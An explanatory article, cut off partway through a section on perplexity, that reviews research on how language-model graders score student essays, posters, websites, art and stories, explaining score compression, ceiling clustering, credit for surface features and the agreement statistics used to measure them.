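# How language models grade creative student work: bunched scores and credit for surface features

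## What counts as a grading error, and how is it measured?

A language-model grader is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that receives student work with scoring instructions and returns a score. Most of the research is on essays. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 65 studies that compared model scores with human scores, all but three from 2024 and 2025.

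People often make two complaints about language model graders. They say the scores vary less than a teacher's, so weak work gets too much credit and the best work too little. They also say the models reward surface features, meaning properties visible without interpreting the work, such as length, vocabulary range, spelling or the presence of an expected element. Testing either complaint requires some agreement on what a grading error is, which psychologists have studied in human raters for about a century.

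### How a language-model grader works

The model receives the student's work, an instruction and usually a rubric, which is a scoring guide that describes the work expected at each score level. A holistic rubric has one overall score, while an analytic rubric has a separate score for each criterion, such as originality or visual communication. The model returns a number and often a short reason.

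*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 versions of one marking prompt on psychology coursework from three UK universities. The versions combined three options for each of three choices. The model got no rubric, a condensed one or the full text. It got no information about how often markers award each grade, those frequencies alone, or the frequencies with a warning against bunching marks in the middle. It was asked to give a mark directly, work criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it. None of the versions included anchor examples, which are pieces already scored by humans that define what a score level means.

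Researchers leave out the reason for a grade more often than any other part of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score essays and capped each reply at 100 tokens (word fragments), which leaves room for little more than the scores. When models do explain their scores, their reasons can be compared with those of human raters, as in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025).

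Grading errors are harder to define and measure in creative work because it has no answer key, as a physics calculation does. A dozen quite different posters for a school play could all meet the brief well. A rubric may ask whether a poster is "original" or "effective", but those criteria are of little use until the grader has worked out what the poster means, what its maker intended and whether it succeeds in its setting. How far a grader goes in doing this is called interpretive depth.

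Experts who do this interpreting carefully still disagree. More than a century ago, Hollingworth noted in *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation* that many judgements of value have no generally accepted measure, and that a researcher may have to settle for checking whether a judge is consistent from one occasion to the next. Some assessors abandon scales and repeatedly pick the better of two pieces, a method called comparative judgement. Everyone else needs a benchmark, a human score to compare with the model's, and "error" means the distance from that benchmark.

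### The errors human raters make

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines the classic errors. A severe rater consistently gives scores that are too low compared with other raters or with benchmark scores, and a lenient rater consistently gives scores that are too high. Central tendency means scoring mostly around the midpoint of the scale. Halo means giving similar scores on conceptually distinct criteria because one general impression influences them all. For example, a poster might get high marks for its lettering because its illustration is lovely.

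Researchers named the different rating errors gradually. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of the field, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) credit Thorndike's 1920 research as the landmark on halo. They treat the "fear of making distinctions" that Kingsbury described in 1922 as the forerunner of central tendency. The term "lenient" followed in 1929 and "severe" in 1931.

The phrase "central tendency of judgment" is older than any of these and comes from laboratory work on perception. Hollingworth (1913), in *Experimental Studies in Judgment*, reprints his 1910 paper on the subject. He showed students a grey square for five seconds, and five seconds later asked them to pick the matching size from 30 squares on a wall. The test squares came in sets of five, and the sets gradually moved up in size, so the same square was first the largest of its set and later the smallest. On average, students picked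 a match 0.21 cm too small when the 7 cm square was the largest in its set, and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. Hollingworth concluded that people adapt to the middle of the series in front of them and pull each judgement toward it.

His "middle" was the middle of the things judged. In rating research, "central tendency" usually refers to bunching at the midpoint of the printed scale, and the usual explanation is that raters are reluctant to make extreme judgements. Saal and colleagues noted that this makes it unclear whether the term covers a rater whose scores all fall near 8 out of 10, since those scores bunch around the rater's own average but are far from the midpoint. They proposed keeping "central tendency" for bunching at the midpoint and using "restriction of range" for bunching anywhere on the scale.

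### Four patterns that look alike

The same distinction matters for language models. "Score compression" means that a model's scores are less spread out than human graders' scores for the same work, wherever on the scale the scores lie. The spread ratio measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the model's scores (roughly, their typical distance from their average) by that of the human scores. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio below 1 means compression.

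Suppose teachers gave five pieces the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale that runs from 1 to 6. Four graders could go wrong on them like this:

| Pattern | Grader's scores | Average difference from teachers | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted average | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| Narrow spread, low on the scale | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | −1.0 | 0.45 |
| Clustering in the middle (central tendency) | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | +0.4 | 0.35 |
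| Clustering at the top (ceiling clustering) | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | +2.6 | 0.35 |

A shifted average means the grader is too lenient or too severe. It is the easiest fault to correct, since subtracting one point from every score restores the teachers' scores exactly. Subtraction can't correct the other three faults, because the grader has lost some of the distinctions between pieces.

Clustering in the middle and clustering at the top have the same spread ratio here, but they hurt different students. When scores cluster in the middle, the weakest piece gains two points and the best loses one. When they cluster at the top, no piece loses points, but the best one now ties with work that the teachers scored two points lower.

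Some accounts of model grading describe the treatment of weak work as "over-scoring deficiencies", which means scoring deficient work above the benchmark, not punishing its faults too heavily. Three of the four graders in the table do this to the weakest piece, including the one whose spread is perfect. Generous scores for weak work are therefore not enough to establish compression without also checking the scores for strong work.

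### The measures, tried on six posters

Here are six student posters, again on a scale from 1 to 6, with benchmark scores from teachers and scores from two graders.

| | Poster 1 | Poster 2 | Poster 3 | Poster 4 | Poster 5 | Poster 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Grader B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Grader A swaps two pairs of neighbouring pieces in the ranking and otherwise agrees with the teachers. Grader B uses only the two middle scores on the scale. Most people would call B the worse grader, but many standard measures do not show the difference.

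Write $h_i$ for the benchmark score of poster $i$, $m_i$ for the grader's score and $n$ for the number of posters. The average difference, or signed bias, is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i).$$

The differences are +1, −1, 0, 0, +1, −1 for A and +2, +1, 0, 0, −1, −2 for B. Both sets add up to zero. B marks the weak posters too high and the strong ones too low, but these errors cancel, so a report that "the model's marks matched the teachers' on average" would be true of both graders. Dropping the signs before averaging separates the two a little, giving a mean absolute error of 0.67 for A and 1.0 for B.

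The spread ratio, with $s_m$ and $s_h$ for the two standard deviations, finds the fault at once:

$$k = \frac{s_m}{s_h}.$$

It is 1.71/1.71 = 1.00 for A and 0.50/1.71 = 0.29 for B.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum (m_i-\bar m)^2}}.$$

The correlation is 0.89 for A and 0.88 for B, almost the same. Correlation ignores the average and spread of the scores, so adding 2 to every score or halving every score leaves it unchanged. Two graders can therefore have similar correlations but very different average scores. On practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found that Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below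 it. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53.

Cohen's kappa starts from exact matches and discounts those that would occur by luck. With $P_o$ for the observed share of matches and $P_e$ for the share expected by chance, as in *Judge's Verdict* (2025),

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Each grader matches the teachers on two of six posters. Chance would produce one match, so each grader has a kappa of 0.20. Kappa treats a one-point miss and a two-point miss as equally bad.

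Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects that. It is the most common measure in this research: Li and colleagues found it in 40 of their 65 studies. It is also the main measure in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026). Without a constant that cancels out, the formula used there is

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}.$$

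$O_{ab}$ is the share of pieces that the human scored $a$ and the model scored $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the gap, a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Grader A gets 0.89 and Grader B gets 0.47.

So QWK does register B's compression, but it mixes it with everything else. A little algebra turns the formula into

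$$\mathrm{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,k}{1 + k^2 + (\bar d/s_h)^2},$$

with correlation, spread ratio and average difference all folded into one number. A low QWK could come from any of them. A respectable QWK can also hide a good deal of compression. Take a grader with a correlation of 0.9, an average difference of zero and only half the human spread. Its QWK is 0.72, which clears the 0.70 that *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) treats as the start of substantial agreement.

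*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that QWK's correction for chance can also make it misleadingly high or low when most scores fall in a few categories. The study therefore adds a simpler measure, the share of scores within one point of each other. On this measure, Grader A gets six out of six and Grader B gets four.

### The benchmark is uncertain too

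All these formulas wrongly treat the human score as the truth. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same material from a speaking test. Their average was almost free of noise, but any two raters correlated at only about 0.39, and a single rater correlated with the group average at about 0.6. A machine that reproduced the group average perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.6 with a typical rater, and a researcher who had only that rater's scores might judge the machine mediocre.

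Agreement between humans varies widely with the task. Sunkavalli reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between two trained raters on four sets of school essays, with the lowest on the set of long narratives. For compulsory units in UK psychology degrees, Corsi and colleagues cite a range of 0.47 to 0.93 from 1997. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), two certified examiners scored stories and emails by 30 learners of Chinese. The examiners' QWK was 0.68 and 0.57 on the two story tasks, and 0.68 and 0.87 on the two email tasks. The sample is small, but the results fit the expectation that raters agree less on open-ended work.

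In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five markers' rankings of physics essays had an average correlation of 0.054, which means they showed almost no agreement. A model compared with marks like these can look accurate by giving a plausible range of marks, even if it can't tell good essays from bad ones.

Noise in the benchmark also distorts the spread ratio, because a rater's errors add spread beyond the real differences in the work. In the speaking test, the estimated reliability of a single rater's fluency scores was 0.37, meaning that real differences between speakers accounted for only 37% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the errors are independent of true fluency, a flawless grader would have a spread ratio of $\sqrt{0.37}$, or about 0.61, against that one rater, and so would look badly compressed.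 The same noise produces regression toward the mean, which can make a grader seem generous to weak work and harsh to strong work. Averaging the scores of several human markers removes much of the error and narrows the human spread, so the same model will show a higher spread ratio against a panel than against a single teacher.

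## What happened when a language model graded student design work?

Both complaints about model grading, narrow scores and credit for surface features, come up in a small study called *Human or AI?* Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) tested a language-model grader on journey maps, posters that trace what a person does and feels while using a product or service. Students had made the maps for a design course at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

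The rubric had three criteria, each with five levels: minimal, developing, satisfactory, strong and exceptional. Empathy measured how well the map captured the user's emotions and needs. Pain points covered the moments of difficulty in the user's experience and the opportunities for improvement they suggest. Visual communication covered layout and imagery.

The grader ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues gave it the rubric and calibrated it on ten maps that teaching assistants had already scored. They adjusted its instructions but did not retrain the model. For the main comparison, they picked ten maps of varying quality and layout and used the course instructor's scores as the benchmark. Teaching assistants also scored these maps.

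On empathy, the instructor's scores ran from 2.0 to 4.5, while the grader's stayed around 4.0, or "strong", almost regardless of the map, so the weakest map gained about two levels and the best lost about half a level. On pain points, the instructor's scores covered the same range, and Khan and colleagues say the grader tended to score too high. The grader's scores for visual communication varied a little more, mostly between 3.0 and 4.5.

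The table gives the number of exact matches with the instructor. The chance figures come from solving the formula for Cohen's kappa using the published agreement and kappa values.

| Criterion | Grader's matches | Expected by chance | Kappa | Assistants' matches | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2 of 10 | 2.2 | −0.026 | 3 of 10 | 2.3 | 0.091 |
| Pain points | 2 of 10 | 2.3 | −0.039 | 3 of 10 | 3.0 | 0.000 |
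| Visual communication | 5 of 10 | 3.4 | 0.242 | 4 of 10 | 3.2 | 0.118 |

### How much can ten posters show?

On every criterion, the grader's and the assistants' match counts differ by one poster. A single changed score could erase the assistants' apparent lead on empathy and pain points, or the grader's on visual communication. Two matches in ten are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 3% to 56%. Even the best result, the grader's kappa of 0.242, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243).

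The kappas near zero on empathy also say less than they seem to. Suppose a grader gives every poster a 4, and the instructor gives a 4 to a share $p$ of them. The observed agreement is $p$. The agreement expected by chance is also $p$, because the grader's score is always 4. So

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p}{1 - p} = 0.$$

That holds whether the instructor's other scores are all 3.5 or all 1. A nearly constant grader automatically gets a kappa near zero, which doesn't show how far off the scores were. The score ranges are better evidence of compression. The instructor's scores ran from 2.0 to 4.5, while the grader's stayed at about 4.0 throughout. Khan and colleagues report no standard deviations, so there is no spread ratio to compare with other studies.

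It also isn't entirely clear whose scores formed the benchmark. The benchmark is the instructor's original course marks in the method section, but the results section refers to "instructor averages", and the accompanying chart plots the average scores of 33 schoolteachers who also marked the maps. If the benchmark was the teachers' average, its scores would be less spread out than one instructor's, and a grader would seldom match them exactly.

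Khan and colleagues calibrated the grader on the assistants' scores and tested it against the instructor's. The assistants matched the instructor on only three or four maps in ten, even though an instructor had reviewed the assistants' scores before they became final. Some of the grader's disagreement with the instructor may therefore have come from the scores it was calibrated on. Its flat scores on empathy are harder to explain that way, because the assistants' scores on the same maps varied.

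Khan and colleagues describe the scores as "mid-to-high". The scores gathered around 4 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so they were compressed in the upper part of the scale. This is not central tendency in the strict sense, and not quite ceiling clustering either. The compression mostly benefits weak work.

### Which scores did the teachers prefer?

The 33 teachers were attending a workshop in June 2025. Most had taught for more than ten years, and chemistry and physics were their most common subjects. After marking the first ten maps by hand, they looked at ten others, each with three unlabelled sets of scores: the assistants', the grader's and a hybrid that averaged the two. They chose the set they agreed with most.

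The assistants' scores won on six maps, the grader's on four and the hybrid's on none. Some of the votes were lopsided in each direction. On one map 81% chose the assistants' scores, and on another 68% chose the grader's. Averaged over the ten maps, the assistants' scores took 46% of the vote, the grader's 35% and the hybrid's 18%. (The published percentages for nine of the maps fit 38 votes exactly and can't all come from 33, so there may be some error in the count.)

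Teachers who didn't know which scores came from a machine often preferred the machine's scores to those of trained assistants, a more favorable result for the grader than the agreement figures. But the teachers voted on whole sets of scores, so we can't tell whether they liked the grader's marks for empathy or only its marks for layout. A grader that gives most work a 4 will also look accurate whenever the work deserves a 4.

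In their comments, teachers liked the grader's speed and the reasons it gave for its scores, and several wanted students to use it for feedback on drafts. They also noticed that it gave much higher scores to some maps that they had rated low. Several thought that marking by hand was fairer because it involved "more connection and understanding of the content". But they also called hand marking slow and subjective, and one said that members of the same group had applied different standards.

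### Why did an earlier grader do better?

Khan and colleagues built their grader using a method from an earlier study at the same university, which had reported acceptable reliability. That study, *The application of GPT-4 in grading design university students' assignment* (Huang, Willems and Poon, 2024), used posters by ten first-year students who had each found a badly lit place and designed lighting for it. An architect and an engineer marked the work out of 100, with 15 marks for the design goal, 35 for a drawing of the site and 50 for an analysis of how people use the place.

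GPT-4 marked the work in three rounds. In the first, it received only the criteria and the maximum marks. Huang and colleagues added the instructors' rubric in the second round and an example of a project that both instructors considered good in the third. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which falls when two graders rank the work differently, spread their marks differently or differ in average severity. The ICC rose from 0.26 in the first round to 0.57 in the second and 0.73 in the third.

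Because they also printed every mark, it is possible to work out what changed.

| Marks from | Average | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Correlation with instructors | Reported ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors (average of two) | 74.8 | 12.4 | 1.00 | | |
| GPT-4, criteria only | 91.8 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 with rubric | 82.8 | 12.6 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with rubric and example | 82.4 | 12.0 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

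Without a rubric, the model's scores clearly clustered near the ceiling, with nine of the ten students between 89 and 95. It marked every project above the instructors' average for that project, by 6.5 marks for the best and 39 for the weakest, which went from 43 to 82. With the rubric, the model gave the weakest project 56, and its scores were spread as widely as the instructors'.

The correlation was about as high at the start as at the end, so the final grader ranked the students about as well as the first had. The large rise in the ICC therefore came mainly from the wider spread and lower average of the scores. However, much of the correlation comes from one very weak project. Without that project, the three correlations are 0.40, −0.02 and 0.60. These may indicate some improvement in ranking, but they are based on only nine students.

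The two instructors agreed more than Huang and colleagues report. The paper gives an ICC of 0.167 between them, but the formula that reproduces its figures for the second and third rounds gives about 0.46 when applied to the printed marks. The instructors' marks also correlate at 0.87. They differed mostly in severity, with the engineer giving 17 more marks on average. The engineer also bunched some marks, giving nine of the ten students 14 out of 15 for their design goal.

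In a separate test, GPT-4 marked the work in the role of either an architect or an engineer. With the rubric and the example, the architect version reached an ICC of 0.72 with the real architect, which Huang and colleagues class as high reliability. But its marks were only about half as spread out as the architect's, with a standard deviation of 7.6 compared with 14.4 (a ratio of 0.53). It gave the weakest project 53, while the architect gave it 32.

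These results contradict those of Khan and colleagues less than they appear to. Khan and colleagues counted exact matches on separate criteria, while Huang and colleagues compared totals out of 100 with a measure that gives credit for near misses. The final GPT-4 grader had an ICC of 0.77 with the engineer, but it matched the engineer's score exactly for only one student in ten. The tasks also differ, and judging whether a site drawing contains the key elements may need less interpretation than judging whether a journey map shows an understanding of its user.

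Huang and colleagues also revised their grader on the same ten students they used to test it, so the final agreement of 0.73 may overstate its accuracy. They checked repeatability using GPT-4 without the rubric, and found ICCs of 0.65 to 0.78 between marks given on different days. The preprint describes 0.73 as good enough for high-stakes exams, but also cites a recommended minimum of 0.85 for such exams. In the journal version, Huang, Willems and Poon (2025) call the results preliminary and say that GPT-4 "may support more consistent grading".

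### Do other models bunch their scores on visual work?

*A Comparative Study of AI and Human Evaluation for Student Website Projects*, presented at a 2025 conference, compared seven models with human grading on nine websites by students at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Feklistova and Kašnikov agreed on a human score from 0 to 5 for each criterion, then gave the models screenshots and the same list of criteria. Colour, contrast, typography, grouping and usability were the five design criteria. The comparison suggests that the models graded very differently from one another.

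In 31 of the 35 combinations of model and design criterion, the model's scores were less spread out than the instructors'. This table averages the results over the five criteria.

| Model | Average spread ratio | Average rank correlation with instructors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 |
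| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.12 (three criteria) |

The two models with the widest spread of scores also ranked the sites most like the instructors did. The individual correlations are uncertain with only nine sites, but the pattern makes sense, because a grader that can't tell the sites apart would give them similar scores. Mistral gave every site a 4 for both grouping and usability, so its correlations for those two criteria can't be calculated.

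The standard significance test did not detect this. Mistral's scores for grouping and usability did not differ significantly from the instructors', because both sets of scores averaged close to 4.

Models that gave a narrow range of scores were not always generous. The instructors were lenient, with a median of 5 for colour and usability, and four of the models scored colour significantly lower than they did. The spread of a model's scores can also change from one task to another. ChatGPT-4.5 spread its design scores almost as widely as the instructors did, but gave all nine projects a 5 for both the readability and the maintainability of their code.

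True central tendency shows up in a model's grading of work by professional tools. *TO-Agents* (2026) compared a model's scores with those of four people for images of structures that software had designed to a brief. On one of the two tasks, a beam that was supposed to branch attractively, the most common disagreement was a human score of 2 against a model score of 3, in 31 of 200 pairs. This pattern did not appear on the other task. The branching beam was also harder for people to judge, which fits the idea that graders give middling scores when they are unsure.

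An early test on science drawings supports the complaint that the best work gets too little credit. In *NERIF*, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, sorted students' drawings of scientific models into three classes. It correctly classified 64% of the drawings in the lowest class but only 26% of those in the highest. It must have marked down the other 74%, since there was no higher class. Any inaccurate grader will push scores inward from both ends of a short scale, but GPT-4V marked down drawings in the highest class about twice as often as it marked up those in the lowest.

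### Do rough drawings get the same generosity?

Where scores bunch can change with the kind of picture. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked six recent models to rate the creativity of two sets of images from 1 to 5. Neither set was coursework. One had 992 polished images that an AI image generator had made from people's word lists, and the other had 1,500 sketches that people had drawn by hand from an unfinished shape.

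The models rated the polished images higher than human raters did. Their averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63, compared with 2.39 for the humans, and most models rarely or never gave a 1. They rated the sketches lower, with averages from 1.79 to 2.19, compared with 2.95 for the humans, and most gave mainly 1s and 2s. The models had been instructed to use the entire scale in both cases, and to judge the sketches on originality and ignore their artistic quality.

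So models don't always grade visual work generously. A student who submits a quick but original sketch might get a lower grade from a model than from a teacher. Orwig and Beaty suspect that models favour images that resemble AI output, but all the polished images in the study were AI-made and all the rough ones were human-made, so the study can't separate the effect of an image's origin from the effect of its polish.

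Despite these shifts, the models often ranked the images much as people did. Correlations with human ratings were 0.57 to 0.68 on the polished images and 0.29 to 0.68 on the sketches. Some of the agreement on the sketches arose because both the models and the human raters gave higher scores to pages with more drawing on them. After allowing for that, the best model's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.56 and the weakest's from 0.29 to 0.17.

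Three of the models also wrote out their reasoning. On sketches whose subject people could agree on, the models identified it at least partly in 65% of cases. Recognising the subject made little difference to how closely their scores matched human creativity ratings, with a correlation of 0.49 when the model recognised it and 0.43 when it did not.

### Are some criteria easier than others?

Khan and colleagues found the best agreement on visual communication, the criterion that depends most on the poster's surface features. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern, with exceptions, in *KidsArtBench*, a much larger study of children's art. They collected 1,046 works by children aged 5 to 15, which art educators scored from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. They tested eight openly available models with a rubric and no extra training.

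The best model had an average QWK of 0.376, compared with 0.564 for two art teachers who rescored the test works. Models generally did well on richness of colour and realism but badly on line combination (how the strokes fit together), where their QWK was rarely above 0.22. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models do well on qualities that can be perceived directly but have difficulty with abstraction and interpretation.

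That division isn't clear-cut. Line combination is visible on the page, and the teachers agreed closely about it, with a QWK of up to 0.878. Imagination is highly abstract, yet Gemma3-27B had a QWK of 0.557 for it, well above the best model's average across all nine criteria.

The same study shows that exact agreement can be misleading, which matters for reading the Singapore percentages. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matched the educators' score for line combination on 72% of the test works, its highest match rate on any criterion. But its QWK for line combination was 0.128, its lowest on any criterion. Most works in the collection had scores of 3 or 4, so a grader could often match the educators' scores without telling good linework from bad.

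Training on educators' scores raised the smaller model's agreement considerably. *Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 for a trained grader. Adding examples to the prompt had less consistent effects. Ye and colleagues added two examples, one from the bottom of the scale and one from the top, and got worse results than with the full rubric alone.

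Giving the models nine examples worked much better in *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early sketches of engineering ideas. Each example was a text description of a design with an expert's ratings, and the models then rated a new sketch. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did best. On uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality, their ratings agreed with experts' ratings almost as closely as experts agreed with each other. On every measure, they did better than two of three novices trained to rate designs.

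In some comparisons, the models agreed with an expert more closely than another expert did. That is an achievement for a prompted model, though agreement between experts is a modest target on criteria where experts often differ. It is unclear how much reasoning helped, because o1 and o3 differ from the comparison model, GPT-4o, in other ways too. Orwig and Beaty tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved the correlation by at most 0.012, and reduced it by 0.075 for one model.

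## How do language models score stories and other creative writing?

In the design studies, scores clustered near the top of the scale most clearly when GPT-4 marked lighting projects without a rubric. Scores for short stories can cluster more tightly than that, even when the model has a written definition of every criterion. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives the clearest example, comparing human and model scores for 200 stories.

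One hundred of the stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from premises that others suggest. The writers were not students, so the study has no teachers' marks. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 100 from different premises on the same forum.

The human scores came from 115 volunteers, who ranged from professors to people outside academia. They rated stories from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on overall creativity and ten related dimensions, including novelty, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail). On average, about 2.2 volunteers read each story, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

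The grader was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download. When Tutone and colleagues first asked it for all 11 scores at once, the scores rose and fell together too closely, which looked like a halo effect. They then asked for one dimension at a time, each in a fresh conversation that contained only the instructions, the dimension's definition and the story. The model replied with a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of up to 30 words and a short excerpt as evidence. They ran the process three times.

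| Dimension | Human-written stories, scored by people | Human-written stories, scored by Llama | Model-written stories, scored by people | Model-written stories, scored by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 4.90 | 3.27 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 4.86 | 3.54 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 4.68 | 3.18 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 4.77 | 3.07 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 4.20 | 3.18 | 4.90 |
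| Fluency | 3.44 | 4.43 | 3.63 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.12 | 4.07 |

Llama's scores show ceiling clustering. People rated the average human-written story near the middle of the scale for creativity, while Llama rated it just below the top. Because Llama could give only whole numbers, an average of 4.90 means that at least about nine in ten of its scores were 5s. It gave every model-written story a 5 on creativity and five other dimensions.

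Llama's scores did not cluster on every measure, however. The published standard errors suggest that, for human-written stories, its creativity scores were about 0.44 times as spread out as people's, while its usefulness scores were about twice as spread out as people's. Usefulness meant how well the story answered its premise, but the published prompt has no place for the premise, so Llama may have had to guess.

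The prompt may also explain some of the 5s. People used a scale from poor to excellent, but Llama's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". Most competent stories contain clear evidence of some creativity, so a grader that took this wording literally would give 5s to many stories that were only fairly good.

### Do models prefer model-written stories?

Llama scored the model-written stories higher on all 11 dimensions, but people scored them significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration.

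Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) notes earlier findings that models can recognise and favour their own writing. But Llama wrote none of these stories, so any preference must have been for model-written prose in general.

The size of the preference for model-written stories is hard to judge because the scores were so close to the maximum. On creativity, Llama rated model-written stories only 0.10 points higher on average, and people rated them 0.11 points higher. Llama's difference was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. The evidence is stronger for novelty, where scores were further from the maximum. Llama rated the model-written stories 0.70 points higher on novelty, and people rated them 0.15 points higher.

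Translation may have hidden some of the difference between the human-written and model-written stories from the human readers. About 91% of these readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories into Italian, so anyone who chose Italian was comparing model-written prose with model-translated prose.

Some human readers also give model-written work much higher scores than student work. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature did all the scoring. The models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the students' 53.4. Spelling and the right level of formality accounted for 45% of the gap.

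In an influential early study, experts rated human-written fiction well above model-written fiction. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted a 1966 creativity test into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no tests for stories. Ten experts, including writing professors and literary agents, applied it to 48 stories. Human-written stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3 and 27.9% for GPT-4, according to a summary in *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025). But the human stories were highly literary, and the models are now several generations old. Whether a high score for a model-written story counts as an error therefore depends on who the human readers are, which human writing the story is compared with, and how old the model is.

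### Could the grader tell better stories from worse ones?

A grader that scores everything too high can still put work in the right order. To check for this, Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation on the human-written stories. It is the share of story pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

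Llama's scores correlated with people's at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These results are weak, but seven of the 11 correlations were statistically significant, so Tutone and colleagues overstate their findings when they write in their discussion that the scores "completely failed to correlate" with human judgements.

Kendall's coefficient also tends to be lower than the ordinary correlation for the same data. If a grader gives most stories the same score, there is little ranking to compare, however good or bad its judgement is.

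### What did the creativity scores track?

People who scored a story highly for creativity also tended to score it highly for novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, and did not correlate with its scores for surprise. Tutone and colleagues conclude that Llama relied on surface features such as detail, while people responded to a story's ideas and their effect.

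That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Llama's scores for human-written stories were closest to the ceiling on elaboration and creativity, so the link between the two depends on the few stories that scored below 5. The prompt also told Llama to give a 3 to any text too short to judge, so a few very short stories could have lost points on both dimensions for that reason alone.

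The human correlations may also be too high, because people rated each story on all 11 dimensions together, which could have produced a halo effect. Llama scored each dimension separately.

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models how important they considered 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 as important, and standards related to novelty ranked highest. The models mostly gave little weight to social and commercial context, such as whether a product was fashionable or came from a known brand.

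Lyu and colleagues then had the same models score 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' scores correlated at 0.41 to 0.52 with the average score from three trained human raters, and the correlations were higher for models that recognised more standards. The ideas were short and practical, so the results may not apply to stories. They make it less likely that all models treat detail as creativity, although a model's stated standards may differ from the ones that shape its scores.

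### Why did less predictable stories score lower?

Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity, which is how unpredictable its wording is to a language model. As a model reads, it gives each possible next token (word fragment) a probability. For a text of $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to token number $i$ after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is then

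$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

If the model gave every token in a story a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

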